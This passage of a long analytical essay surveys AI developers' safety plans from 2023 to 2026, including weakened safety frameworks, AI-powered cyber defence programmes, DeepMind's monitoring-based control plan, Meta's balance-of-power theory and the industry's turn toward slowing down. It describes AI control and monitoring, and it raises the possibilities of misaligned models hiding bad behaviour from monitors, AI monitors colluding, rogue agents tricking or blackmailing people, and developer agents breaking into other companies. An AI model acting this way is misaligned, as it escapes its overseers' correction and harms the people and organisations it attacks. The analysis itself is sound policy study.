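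The panel included Stuart Russell and David Krueger, researchers who already had serious concerns about advanced AI, so a different panel might have given higher grades. Its finding about the pause promises depends less on opinion, because anyone can compare the documents. Zhu's separate comparison also found more weakening than strengthening. Mistral, which did not complete the survey, told Axios that the index penalizes companies that let customers download and modify their models. It argued that open models prevent a few companies from deciding in secret what is safe for everyone. That may be a good reason to publish a model that is not dangerous, but a developer can't recall a published model that turns out to have crossed a threshold.

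### Checking what companies do

All of these measures are based on what companies publish, and a company could be more or less careful than its framework requires. OpenAI, for example, paused some of its training in 2026, a year after it gave itself more freedom to adjust its safeguards.

Anthropic reviewed its own first year under the policy and found that one set of tests had finished three days late. More seriously, some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, which could make a model look safer than it was. Anthropic concluded that the risk from these lapses was minimal.

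Version 3 includes somewhat more outside checking. About once a year, a third party is to review whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. An outside expert must review a Risk Report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review and approve the reviewer.

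California's Senate Bill 53 adds a penalty of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. It is unclear what would count as a violation, and the fine gives companies a reason to write "may" where they once wrote "will". The law also requires developers to justify any material change to their frameworks. It doesn't require them to list the changes, though Zhu recommends adding that requirement. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate compliance framework, which lists the changes in each of its four versions. But Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions, so outsiders can't check the list against them.

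## 2023 to 2026: using AI to build defences against AI

A company that pauses at a danger threshold cannot control what its rivals release. Another way to deal with a careless rival is to make the rest of the world harder to hurt. The best-known version of this idea came from outside the AI companies. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, set it out in a 10,000-word essay in November 2023, in response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023).

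In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) agreed with Andreessen that delaying technology is usually very harmful, but thought AI different enough from other inventions to need unusual care. He proposed defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", which means advancing defensive technologies faster than those that help attackers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he contrasted island powers, which he thought tended towards freedom and trade, with the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered. He thought good defences could make the whole world "more like mountains and rivers", where attacking others is harder.

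He sorted defences into four categories:

| Category | Threat | Examples of defences |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | War and collapsing supply chains | Satellite internet, ways to live without distant suppliers |
| Small-scale physical (biological) | Natural or engineered disease | Vaccines, cleaner indoor air |
| Cyber | Attacks that any reasonable person would recognize as attacks | Secure software, cryptography |
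| Information | Deception, where people may disagree about who is attacking whom | Notes that users add to misleading posts, prediction markets |

Buterin admitted that none of this yet dealt with superintelligent AI. These defences help against people who misuse a tool, but a system far more capable than the defenders could look for weaknesses they had missed.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have offered

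OpenAI's founders had hoped that many people with AI would keep the few who misused it in check, so using AI to build defences against AI suited the company. When Sam Altman announced OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, he said its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, would begin with a $25 billion commitment to curing disease and to "AI resilience". He used "AI resilience" to mean anything that could help society through the arrival of AGI, including technical safety, cybersecurity and help with economic disruption. He did not say how much would go to each purpose or when. In March 2026 the foundation pledged $1 billion in grants, equal to 4% of the $25 billion, with some of it for people who lose their jobs to AI (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*).

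Cybersecurity soon became the main concern. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that its models' score on practice hacking challenges had risen from 27% to 76% in three months.

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The project gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers exploited them. Anthropic promised $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security. About 50 partners had access at first, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026), and Anthropic later admitted 150 more organizations. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd) reports that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with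 another programme into three levels of access. Anthropic also began offering free scans to any open-source project that asks.

OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which has two main levels. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as investigating break-ins and analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red is for finding new flaws and proving that an attacker could exploit them. OpenAI approves all verified government bodies for Blue at half price, and they can apply separately for Red. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* added $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support for organizations that run essential services. *Daybreak* says this support covers six months and includes local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. OpenAI at first gave its newest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, to only a few approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI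 model*).

Both companies face a conflict between spreading defensive tools and keeping them from attackers. OpenAI subtitled its April 2026 plan "An Action Plan for Democratizing AI-Powered Cyber Defense", and Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reported the company's view that these tools should not be only for governments and large organizations. But defenders have an advantage only while attackers lack the same model, and each new customer is another way it could leak. Buterin had said that the "d" in d/acc could also stand for decentralization, but in practice two companies now decide who counts as a defender.

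### The defender's window

In August 2026, shortly after OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company, Brockman argued in *The Defender's Window* that organizations had only a short time to repair their systems. Earlier that year, OpenAI had begun releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders. Other companies had since released open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, with cyber abilities only a few months behind the best. Brockman wrote that companies could make the internet "more secure than it has ever been" if they acted decisively, but he did not say how anyone would measure that.

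OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and more than a hundred other organizations signed an open letter calling for a worldwide surge in cyber defence. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to require AI developers, companies that host or sell AI systems, and users to secure the systems they control. It called the time before powerful hacking tools became widely available a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage" and said defenders should use it to find and fix weaknesses.

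OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* gives two reasons why defenders are ahead. They can show an AI agent their own code, which outsiders often cannot see, and they can use frontier models before attackers have anything as good.

Suppose that attackers get a new capability H months after defenders do, and that defenders need R months to find the flaws it exposes, repair them and install the repairs everywhere. Defenders close the flaws in time only if R is less than H, and they must do this again with each new model. If H is four months, and finding and checking a flaw takes two months and patching it takes three, the system is open to attack for a month. Three months is realistic for patching, since the credit rating agency Moody's found in October 2026 that organizations typically took that long to patch flaws that attackers were exploiting.

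### Pachocki's case for training quickly

In September 2026 Pachocki gave "the need to build defensive systems" against other AI as the best argument he could see for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He expected agents to be able to get into all but the most secure infrastructure. He also expected some to pursue their own objectives and to bargain with, trick or blackmail people to get help. He thought defenders would need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection.

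He added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness", and that racing forward regardless of the consequences seemed absurd given the stakes. But he gave no test for telling necessary speed from recklessness. Without one, a developer can always say that defenders need its next model, because attackers will always be catching up with the current one.

His argument supports staying ahead of attackers, which may not require going as fast as possible. If attackers use open-weight models whose developers learn from the frontier and always trail it by four months, faster progress gives defenders more dangerous capabilities to prepare for without lengthening their head start. If those developers advance at their own pace whatever OpenAI does, going faster does lengthen the head start, and slowing down alone would shorten it. Both are probably true to some extent, so a slowdown that left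 out open-weight developers would shorten defenders' head start.

Pachocki's condition that defensive AI be aligned is also hard to meet. A defensive agent needs access to source code, networks and sometimes passwords, so a misaligned one would already be inside the systems it was supposed to protect. Pachocki reported in the same essay that OpenAI was losing some of its ability to monitor how its models reason.

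### What Glasswing has fixed

Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws it has found in open-source software, so outsiders can check some of Glasswing's results. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, analysed the version of 2 November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, an article for Infosecurity Magazine, reports his breakdown:

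| Status | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Of those listed: duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Maintainers, the people who look after an open-source program, are often volunteers. They had fixed 217 of 5,276 flaws, or about 4%, not counting duplicates and withdrawn reports. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that between early September and early November, Anthropic's count of findings rose by 11,813, while its count of fixes rose by only 15.

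KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared these figures with Anthropic's dashboard and found VulnCheck's reading too harsh. The dashboard lists 629 flaws that maintainers have published fixes for, including cases where they never replied to Anthropic. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, so about 12% had a fix. The dashboard also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. I think 12% is the better estimate for open-source software, but it is still low. There is no public figure for the partners.

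Garrity also noted that attackers were known to have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws he had traced to Anthropic. He took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. The low count is weak evidence of that, because attackers never use most flaws, and Glasswing is supposed to get flaws fixed before anyone exploits them.

The complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer tool that much other software relies on. Of 34 published reports from Anthropic, the curl project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated six as low severity, with nine still to assess. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source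 software* (2026) said the company's staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Some projects then agreed to receive unchecked reports and check them themselves.

Companies do much better with their own systems. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). OpenAI assigned more than 250 people to a similar effort and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. It also had trouble with noise, identifying 37% of its findings as duplicates. But both companies own the code they are repairing and can order their engineers to work on it.

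Paying for more help also seems to work outside the companies. In Patch the Planet, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits have experts check each finding and test a repair before a maintainer sees it. They have identified 1,885 issues in 65 projects and produced 661 patches. Maintainers accepted 458 patches, which is 69% of those produced and 24% of the number of issues. The figures are OpenAI's own, and its issues may not be comparable to Anthropic's, but maintainers can respond faster to a tested repair than to an unchecked warning.

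AI can write the repairs too, though not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious, complex flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Few patches met that standard. Many closed only some of the ways to exploit the flaw, or passed the tests without removing the cause. OpenAI reports that it had to reverse only 0.53% of the fixes in its own systems, but an incomplete patch may never cause a problem that leads anyone to reverse it. Mierczuk and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, and newer versions of both models have since been released, so the success rate on ordinary flaws today is probably higher.

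### Why finding flaws faster is not enough

An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw to get in. Suppose a company's systems contain 200 serious flaws and it has a 99% chance of repairing each one in time, independently of the others. The chance that it repairs them all is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. If AI finds 200 more flaws, the company has to repair each flaw more reliably to keep the same odds.

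Secrecy also protects an unrepaired flaw for less time than it used to. Researchers who find a flaw usually give the maintainer a set period to fix it before they publish the details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut that period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in 2027. Anthropic made the change because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). For example, an attacker with a 10% chance of finding a flaw in any given month would have a 27% chance of finding it within three months. But a shorter deadline helps only if maintainers can meet it, because otherwise attackers may get the details before users get a repair.

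Releasing a fix is also risky, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Anyone who has not installed the update is then in more danger.

Attackers don't rely only on new flaws. Brockman writes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face using both previously unknown flaws and login details that had leaked onto the internet. In its October paper, OpenAI lists weak access controls and underfunded maintenance among the problems that have persisted for decades. Organizations have long known how to deal with these problems, and having a smarter model does not ensure that they will.

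Defenders have one large advantage in the long run, because a program contains a limited number of flaws and its developers can search for them before release, when attackers have not yet seen it. Brockman says OpenAI is training models to write "superhumanly secure code", and that models good at mathematics can help prove that software meets a security specification. If these practices became normal, old flaws would gradually disappear and few new ones would replace them. But a proof covers only what the specification includes, and it can't stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller.

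### Biological threats

Biological defences take much longer to build. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Regulators did not authorize the first mRNA vaccines until that December, and people in many countries waited much longer for a dose. Trials, manufacturing and distribution took almost all of that time. AI can speed up some of this work, but it helps most with design, which was already the fastest step.

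Defences that work against any germ may therefore be more useful against a new pathogen. Filters and ultraviolet lamps can clean indoor air even when nobody knows what is in it. Altman endorsed this kind of defence in his 2026 principles, and Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, reported progress on open-source vaccines and "growing recognition" of the value of healthy indoor air. But millions of buildings still have to be equipped, and a company cannot do that by giving away AI credits.

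Attackers are slower in biology too, because they need materials, laboratory skills and somewhere to work. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen for dangerous sequences. But if a freely available model could help someone make a pathogen four months after a frontier model first could, defenders could do very little in that time, whereas a well-run bank might be able to repair its software. For biological weapons, keeping the capability away from attackers therefore matters more than a short head start, and developers cannot keep it from them once somebody has released the model's weights.

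### Whether defence can be an end state

Some defences, such as clean indoor air and software with a sound security proof, would still protect people after attackers got better AI, at least against the threats they were built for. A world with enough of these defences would resemble Buterin's mountains and rivers, and could count as an end state. Daybreak and Glasswing contribute to such a world when they permanently remove a flaw.

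Much of what the companies now offer depends instead on defenders having better models than attackers, so it has to succeed again with each new generation of models. Brockman calls security "a cat-and-mouse game", and OpenAI describes its defence as a continuous operation. If open-weight developers match the frontier every four months, defenders have to succeed three times a year. Faster AI progress would make them do so more often, or make each time harder.

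It is also unclear what would count as failure. After a major attack, OpenAI could conclude either that the plan had failed or that defenders needed stronger models sooner. Its October paper at least treats defence as one part of a larger programme that includes pacing frontier AI development.

Buterin had reached a similar position by January 2025. In case legal liability for AI companies and users proved too weak, he suggested giving the world the ability to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, so that people would have time to prepare.

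## 2023 to 2026: the plans of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence

Even if defences can limit the harm that a dangerous AI does, a developer has to explain why its own most capable systems would be safe. Google DeepMind relies on layers of technical safeguards, and Meta relies on a balance of power. Elon Musk has hoped that curiosity will make xAI's systems safe. Microsoft wants to limit what its AI can do. Safe Superintelligence originally planned to stay out of the market until it had solved the safety problem.

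### Google DeepMind: two lines of defence

DeepMind's founders had hoped to be far enough ahead to slow down near the end of development. By April 2025 the company had several close competitors, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) set out a plan that does not depend on a lead. The plan is meant to prevent "severe harm", meaning incidents bad enough to significantly harm humanity, from AI that matches or beats 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

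They argue that developers of most technologies can release a product in stages, watch for problems and fix them, but that this approach doesn't work for severe harms, because the first one would already be a disaster. They compare the situation to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to work out on paper that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

The plan rests on five assumptions:

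1. Developers will keep building AI in broadly the current way.
2. AI will not stop improving at human level.
3. Nobody knows when very powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible. Safeguards therefore have to be ones that developers can add quickly to existing systems.
4. AI may speed up AI research, which would speed up AI further.
5. Progress will be approximately continuous. If computing power and research effort grow gradually, general capabilities will not suddenly leap ahead.

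The fifth assumption lets DeepMind test its methods as it goes and leave the most extreme capabilities for later. But it limits only the size of each step, not how quickly the steps come. Suppose researchers need three months to find and fix the problems in each new generation of models. If generations are a year apart, they have plenty of time. If automated research produces a new generation every month, each step may be as small as before, but three more generations will have arrived by the time the first fix is ready. Shah and colleagues recognize this danger and suggest that AI take on more of the safety work. But they see automation as a way to speed up alignment research, not as the main goal, which they say it is for OpenAI.

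Google DeepMind concentrates on two dangers: people misusing AI, and AI knowingly acting against its developer's intentions, or misalignment. To prevent misuse, it tests models for dangerous abilities, restricts access to them and protects them from theft. It has two lines of defence against misalignment.

The first is to train a model that has the right goals. People will struggle to judge the work of a system that knows more than they do, much as most people can't tell whether a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is good. DeepMind would therefore use AI to help them. For example, two copies of a model could each look for flaws in the other's answers and explain them to a person. Developers would also search for situations where the model behaves badly and train it on those.

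The second line of defence is designed for cases where the first has failed. DeepMind would treat the model like an employee who might be a spy, limiting what it can reach and recording what it does. A monitoring system that takes little compute would check all the model's output and pass anything suspicious to a more capable monitor. Shah and colleagues caution against using the monitor's findings in training, because the model might learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

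Two lines of defense are better than one, but a flaw in AI-assisted judging would weaken both, because the training and the more capable monitors would both use it. An AI monitor might also be misaligned and choose not to report what it sees. Shah and colleagues said that any argument for relying on supervision must hold even if the AIs collude. The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it could not cause severe harm even if it tried, but they warned that this argument might soon stop working. They also said they were "far from" being able to certify a model by understanding how it works inside.

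The plan leaves out most of what an end-state plan needs. Shah and colleagues call governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work, but they do not cover it. They also set aside new dangers from superintelligence and harms that arise from the way many people, companies and AIs interact. They acknowledge that if one developer adds safeguards and another does not, an attacker can use the less secure system. They leave it to society to decide how much harm counts as severe.

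DeepMind's later changes were to its safety framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, the September 2025 version added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers and extended more safeguards to models used widely within the company. Accounts of the world after AGI come instead from Demis Hassabis, who has proposed international institutions and in 2026 endorsed slowing down, though these are mostly his personal statements.

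### Meta: a superintelligence for everyone

In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, was inherently safer than closed AI because more people could inspect it and no single company could keep the power to itself. In his letter of 30 July 2025, *Personal Superintelligence*, he still wanted that power to be widely shared but was more hesitant about open source. He wanted everyone to have a superintelligence that helped them pursue their own goals, but wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025) took this as a sign that Meta might publish less. Zuckerberg did not say what would make a model too dangerous to publish.

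A year later, Zuckerberg set out a fuller theory in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026. He called a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and said that Meta would soon resume releasing some open-source models. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, pointed out that a Meta model had hacked another company only days before the essay appeared.

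Zuckerberg thinks it is a mistake to try to build one benevolent superintelligence, because people want incompatible things and any single system would have to favour some people over others. He would rather have billions of agents, each aligned to its own user within legal and safety limits, and several developers whose models have different values. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He considers it most dangerous for a leading developer to train powerful models and keep them for itself.

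This is close to what OpenAI's founders believed in 2015, and like their plan, it is weakest against biological weapons. Zuckerberg responds that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have. He would control physical materials, speed up the approval of new treatments, and change course if harmful cases began to appear. But such attacks have been rare partly because they take skill, and AI might reduce the skill needed. Shah and colleagues also rule out waiting for harmful cases when the harms are severe.

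He argues that people won't trust agents with sensitive tasks unless the agents serve their interests, so if billions of people come to use them, developers "will have solved alignment" to individuals. But people can only withhold trust over problems they notice. An agent that served its users well while it was weak, or that misled them skilfully, would be just as popular as an aligned one.

Zuckerberg addresses recursive self-improvement, the hardest case for a balance of power. He writes that a self-improving AI might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt, and could then outweigh everyone else while running on a fraction of the world's computers. He proposes that developers and cloud companies build enough computing power to stay competitive in self-improvement while people direct the "significant majority" of it.

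His own figure shows why a majority of the computers may not be enough. If a share *s* of the world's computing power runs a self-improving AI that is *k* times as efficient as everyone else's, that AI has this share of the total intelligence:

ks / (ks + 1 − s)

With *k* at 100, an AI running on 1% of the computers would have about half of the total, and one running on 10% would have about 92%. The balance survives only if everyone else's agents get the same improvements quickly. Zuckerberg could answer that Meta would share them, but everyone's safety would then depend on how quickly it did so.

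He also suggests that several developers might reach self-improvement at about the same time and that their systems might restrain one another, though he admits there is no clear reason to expect those systems to be benevolent. If any of them behaved harmfully, he thinks developers should "coordinate and adjust". He accepts that taking longer to deal with new risks may be safer if American developers lead by more than a few months. Otherwise, he argues, holding up American releases by even a month could let foreign developers race ahead. He proposes giving the government partly trained versions of new models so that it can prepare without delaying the launch.

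Zuckerberg wrote that no one, including him, should be the sole decision-maker, and promised that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them. This promise is more specific than anything in the 2025 letter and provides a real check, but Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes that elect those directors.

### xAI: a curious AI would keep us

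In a Fox News interview in April 2023, three months before he announced xAI, Musk said that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe. The company is now called SpaceXAI (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*).

This plan would keep people safe only if three things were true. Developers must give the AI a lasting desire for the truth. The AI must find people more interesting than anything else it could use the same land, energy and materials for. And it must satisfy its curiosity about people while letting them live as they wish.

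The first is the alignment problem with a different goal. If developers reward an AI for answers that people judge to be true, it might learn to please the judges. The second does not follow from people being interesting, because the AI would compare them with everything else it might study or build. The third is the weakest. Biologists find mice extremely interesting and keep millions of them in cages. A curious AI might learn most of what it wanted to know from a small captive population or from detailed recordings. It could also understand what people want without wanting to provide it.

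A better argument for truth-seeking is that an AI that reported honestly on its own plans and mistakes would be much easier to supervise. But people would then be safe because they could see and correct what the AI was doing, and its interest in them would hardly matter. xAI's safety framework once set a loose numerical limit on dishonesty, but the company later removed it. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found evidence that xAI had started to engage with existential safety, but found no strategy for it. Musk endorsed slowing down in 2026, which would be hard to explain if he thought an AI's curiosity was enough to keep people safe.

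### Microsoft: superintelligence with limits

Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its consumer AI business. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI at first limited what he could build (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*). In November 2025 he announced his own superintelligence team and stated what it would and would not try to make.

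In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) separates containing an AI (securing and controlling it) from aligning it (making it care enough about people not to harm them), and wants containment first. He says every company and government in the world would have to do both "constantly, in perpetuity" for a system that keeps improving itself. He wrote that nobody he had met, including AI developers and safety researchers, had a reassuring answer for how to do this.

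He therefore proposes to build "humanist superintelligence", which would consist mostly of systems that are far better than people in one field, such as medicine or clean energy, with real limits on how much they do by themselves. He hopes this would provide nearly all the benefits of AI without the uncontrollable risks, whatever the state of alignment research. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission" and that he was prepared to give up some capability to keep people in control.

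The idea is sensible up to a point, because a system that only diagnoses diseases has less opportunity to do harm than one that can do anything. Suleyman's main example is MAI-DxO, which solved 85% of a set of notoriously difficult medical cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with about 20% for doctors. But MAI-DxO is an "orchestrator", a program that directs other models through the steps of a diagnosis, and it got its best results with o3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The medical system was narrow because of how Microsoft used o3, which could also write software or plan a fraud for somebody else.

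Suleyman also wants everyone to have an AI companion that helps with learning, work and everyday problems. He would need to say how much autonomy such a very general product could have, but he gives no limit that an outsider could check.

He acknowledges a "collective action problem" among competitors, in which less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely. He says that overcoming it will take coordination among companies and governments. He begins the discussion by being open about Microsoft's plans, which is a modest start, but any rival that sells a more autonomous product could still put pressure on Microsoft to abandon its restraint.

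### Safe Superintelligence: build in private, release once

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, as Hetzner (2024) reported. The company's website described "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence, with nothing to sell in the meantime. SSI promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead of them, so that it could "scale in peace". It did not say how to measure whether safety was ahead.

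Safe Superintelligence's plan is almost the reverse of OpenAI's iterative deployment. Sutskever explained its appeal to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, saying that a company without products can avoid the market "rat race", which forces difficult trade-offs on companies, and concentrate on research until it is ready to enter the market.

By then he was less sure. When Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe" and gave two reasons the plan might change. The first was that superintelligence might take a long time. He thought an AI that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. The second was that people need to see powerful AI to understand it. He said an essay about what AI will do may be interesting, but seeing an AI do it is "incomparable". He expected that once people saw AI that felt powerful, governments would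 want to act and AI companies would become much more paranoid about safety. If a company builds its AI in secret, others don't see the evidence that he thinks would make them careful.

Patel added that planes and the Linux operating system became safer mainly because people used them, found failures and fixed them. Sutskever replied that even the original plan would have involved a gradual release. He used to picture superintelligence as a finished mind that can do every job, but now compares it to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and learns each job by doing it. On this view, much of the system's ability would develop after release, so SSI could not complete all its safety work beforehand.

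Sutskever has also said he would like the first superintelligences to care about sentient life in general. He thinks this may be easier to achieve than care for humans alone, because the AI would itself be sentient. Patel objected that nearly all sentient beings might eventually be AIs, so such a system could have little reason to put people first. Sutskever accepted that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion. He thought capping the power of the strongest systems would help, but was not sure how to do it.

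SSI has also faced competition. Meta tried to buy it, and after Sutskever refused, Gross left to join Meta. By August 2026 SSI had raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), and had published no research in two years. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) quoted an investor as saying that SSI planned to release its first model that month. Releasing it would mean giving up SSI's original plan, unless the model is already a safe superintelligence.

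A release would also help rivals. Sutskever told Patel that when one company finds a new approach, others learn that "something different is possible" and try to work out how it was done. Building in private can give SSI time to make its own system safe, but after a release it cannot make its imitators equally careful.

### What Chinese developers have published

Less is on record about the plans of China's leading developers. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no public existential-risk policy at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, said it was still working on its strategy. In May 2024 it had signed the Seoul AI summit's safety commitments, along with OpenAI, Google and others. These included a promise to publish a safety framework.

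In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a three-stage route to superintelligence, ending with AI that improves itself. The plan mainly covered building the technology and did not cover how the world would stay safe afterwards.

These companies may still have plans, since the institute could assess only what it found in public, and a Chinese company may prefer to discuss such matters with its own government. DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish the weights of many of their models, as Meta has done. They might do this because they believe widely shared AI is safer, or just because it is a good way to win customers. Other developers can't rely on a plan they have never seen, and this is a problem because several of the plans above need Chinese companies to cooperate.

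### How far the plans agree

The five developers disagree most about whose wishes a superintelligence should follow.

| Developer | Who or what should direct the result | How it would deal with a careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The developer's intentions, with society setting the acceptable risk | Leaves this to governance and shared standards |
| Meta | Each user | Everyone else's AI keeps the rival's in check |
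| xAI | The AI's own curiosity | The truth-seeking argument does not cover this |
| Microsoft | People in general, with no named decision-maker | Asks companies and governments to coordinate |
| Safe Superintelligence | An AI that cares about sentient life | Hopes that developers will converge on similar aims and perhaps agree to limits |

DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft want AI that does what people tell it, so they have to decide whose instructions it should follow. Musk and Sutskever rely more on the AI's own values. An AI with good values might refuse to help a tyrant, but if its values are slightly wrong, people may have no way to overrule it.

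Sutskever has also identified a weakness in Meta's end state that would remain even if every agent were perfectly loyal. He imagines an AI that earns money for its owner, argues for the owner's interests in politics and sends back a short report, which the owner reads before telling the AI to keep going. Power would be as widely spread as Zuckerberg wants, but the owner would no longer be taking part, which Sutskever calls "a precarious place to be". The only lasting solution he could offer was for people to become partly AI, which he said he didn't like.

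Only Zuckerberg expects competition between developers to make the world safer. Shah and colleagues, Suleyman and Sutskever all think that it is not enough for one developer to be careful and that its rivals will have to cooperate. None of them has proposed a way to get an unwilling rival to cooperate.

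## June to September 2026: why developers began to ask for slower progress

In January 2026 Dario Amodei called any substantial slowing of AI "fundamentally untenable", and in February Anthropic dropped its promise that it would pause even if its rivals did not. By September Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had publicly agreed with him.

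### June: an option to slow down, and tests like those for aircraft

Anthropic took the first step on 4 June with *When AI builds itself*, a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. By then, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity.

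Favaro and Clark also tested Claude's research judgment. They picked 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had gone down a wrong path, and had a separate copy of Claude judge whether a model would have chosen a better next step. Claude Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of the previous November. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Claude was getting better at avoiding researchers' mistakes but could not yet replace their judgment.

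They concluded that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Anthropic expected to slow down if other developers at or near the frontier did so too and everyone could verify it. Several well-funded companies in several countries would have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. They would also need a way to detect cheating, and a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Anthropic could have paused alone immediately, but it argued that this would mainly change which company was in front.

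Anthropic's restraint still depended on its rivals, as it had since February, but the company now promised to help build ways of checking them.

Willison (2026) quoted an objection from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who said there was an easier way to stop AI from accelerating its own development. The company with the best model could agree not to use it for frontier research, while letting everyone else use it. Howard didn't want a slowdown, but thought a company asking for one should start with this rule. The rule would remove the leader's advantage, but it would not stop frontier models from improving, because the company in second place could use the leader's model to build a better one.

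The same month, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws were no longer enough. He had supported them because nobody could yet tell what form the dangers would take, and detailed rules written too early might have missed the important ones. Mythos Preview's hacking abilities persuaded him that the risks were "clearly here". He now wanted binding tests modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. An outside body would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model failed, the government could block its release.

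Amodei did not ask for slower progress in this essay. A power to block releases does little to prevent a model from causing harm while its developer is still testing it, as an OpenAI model did the following month. Amodei acknowledged that the most powerful systems might soon be more like nuclear material than aircraft, and that governments might then need stricter rules.

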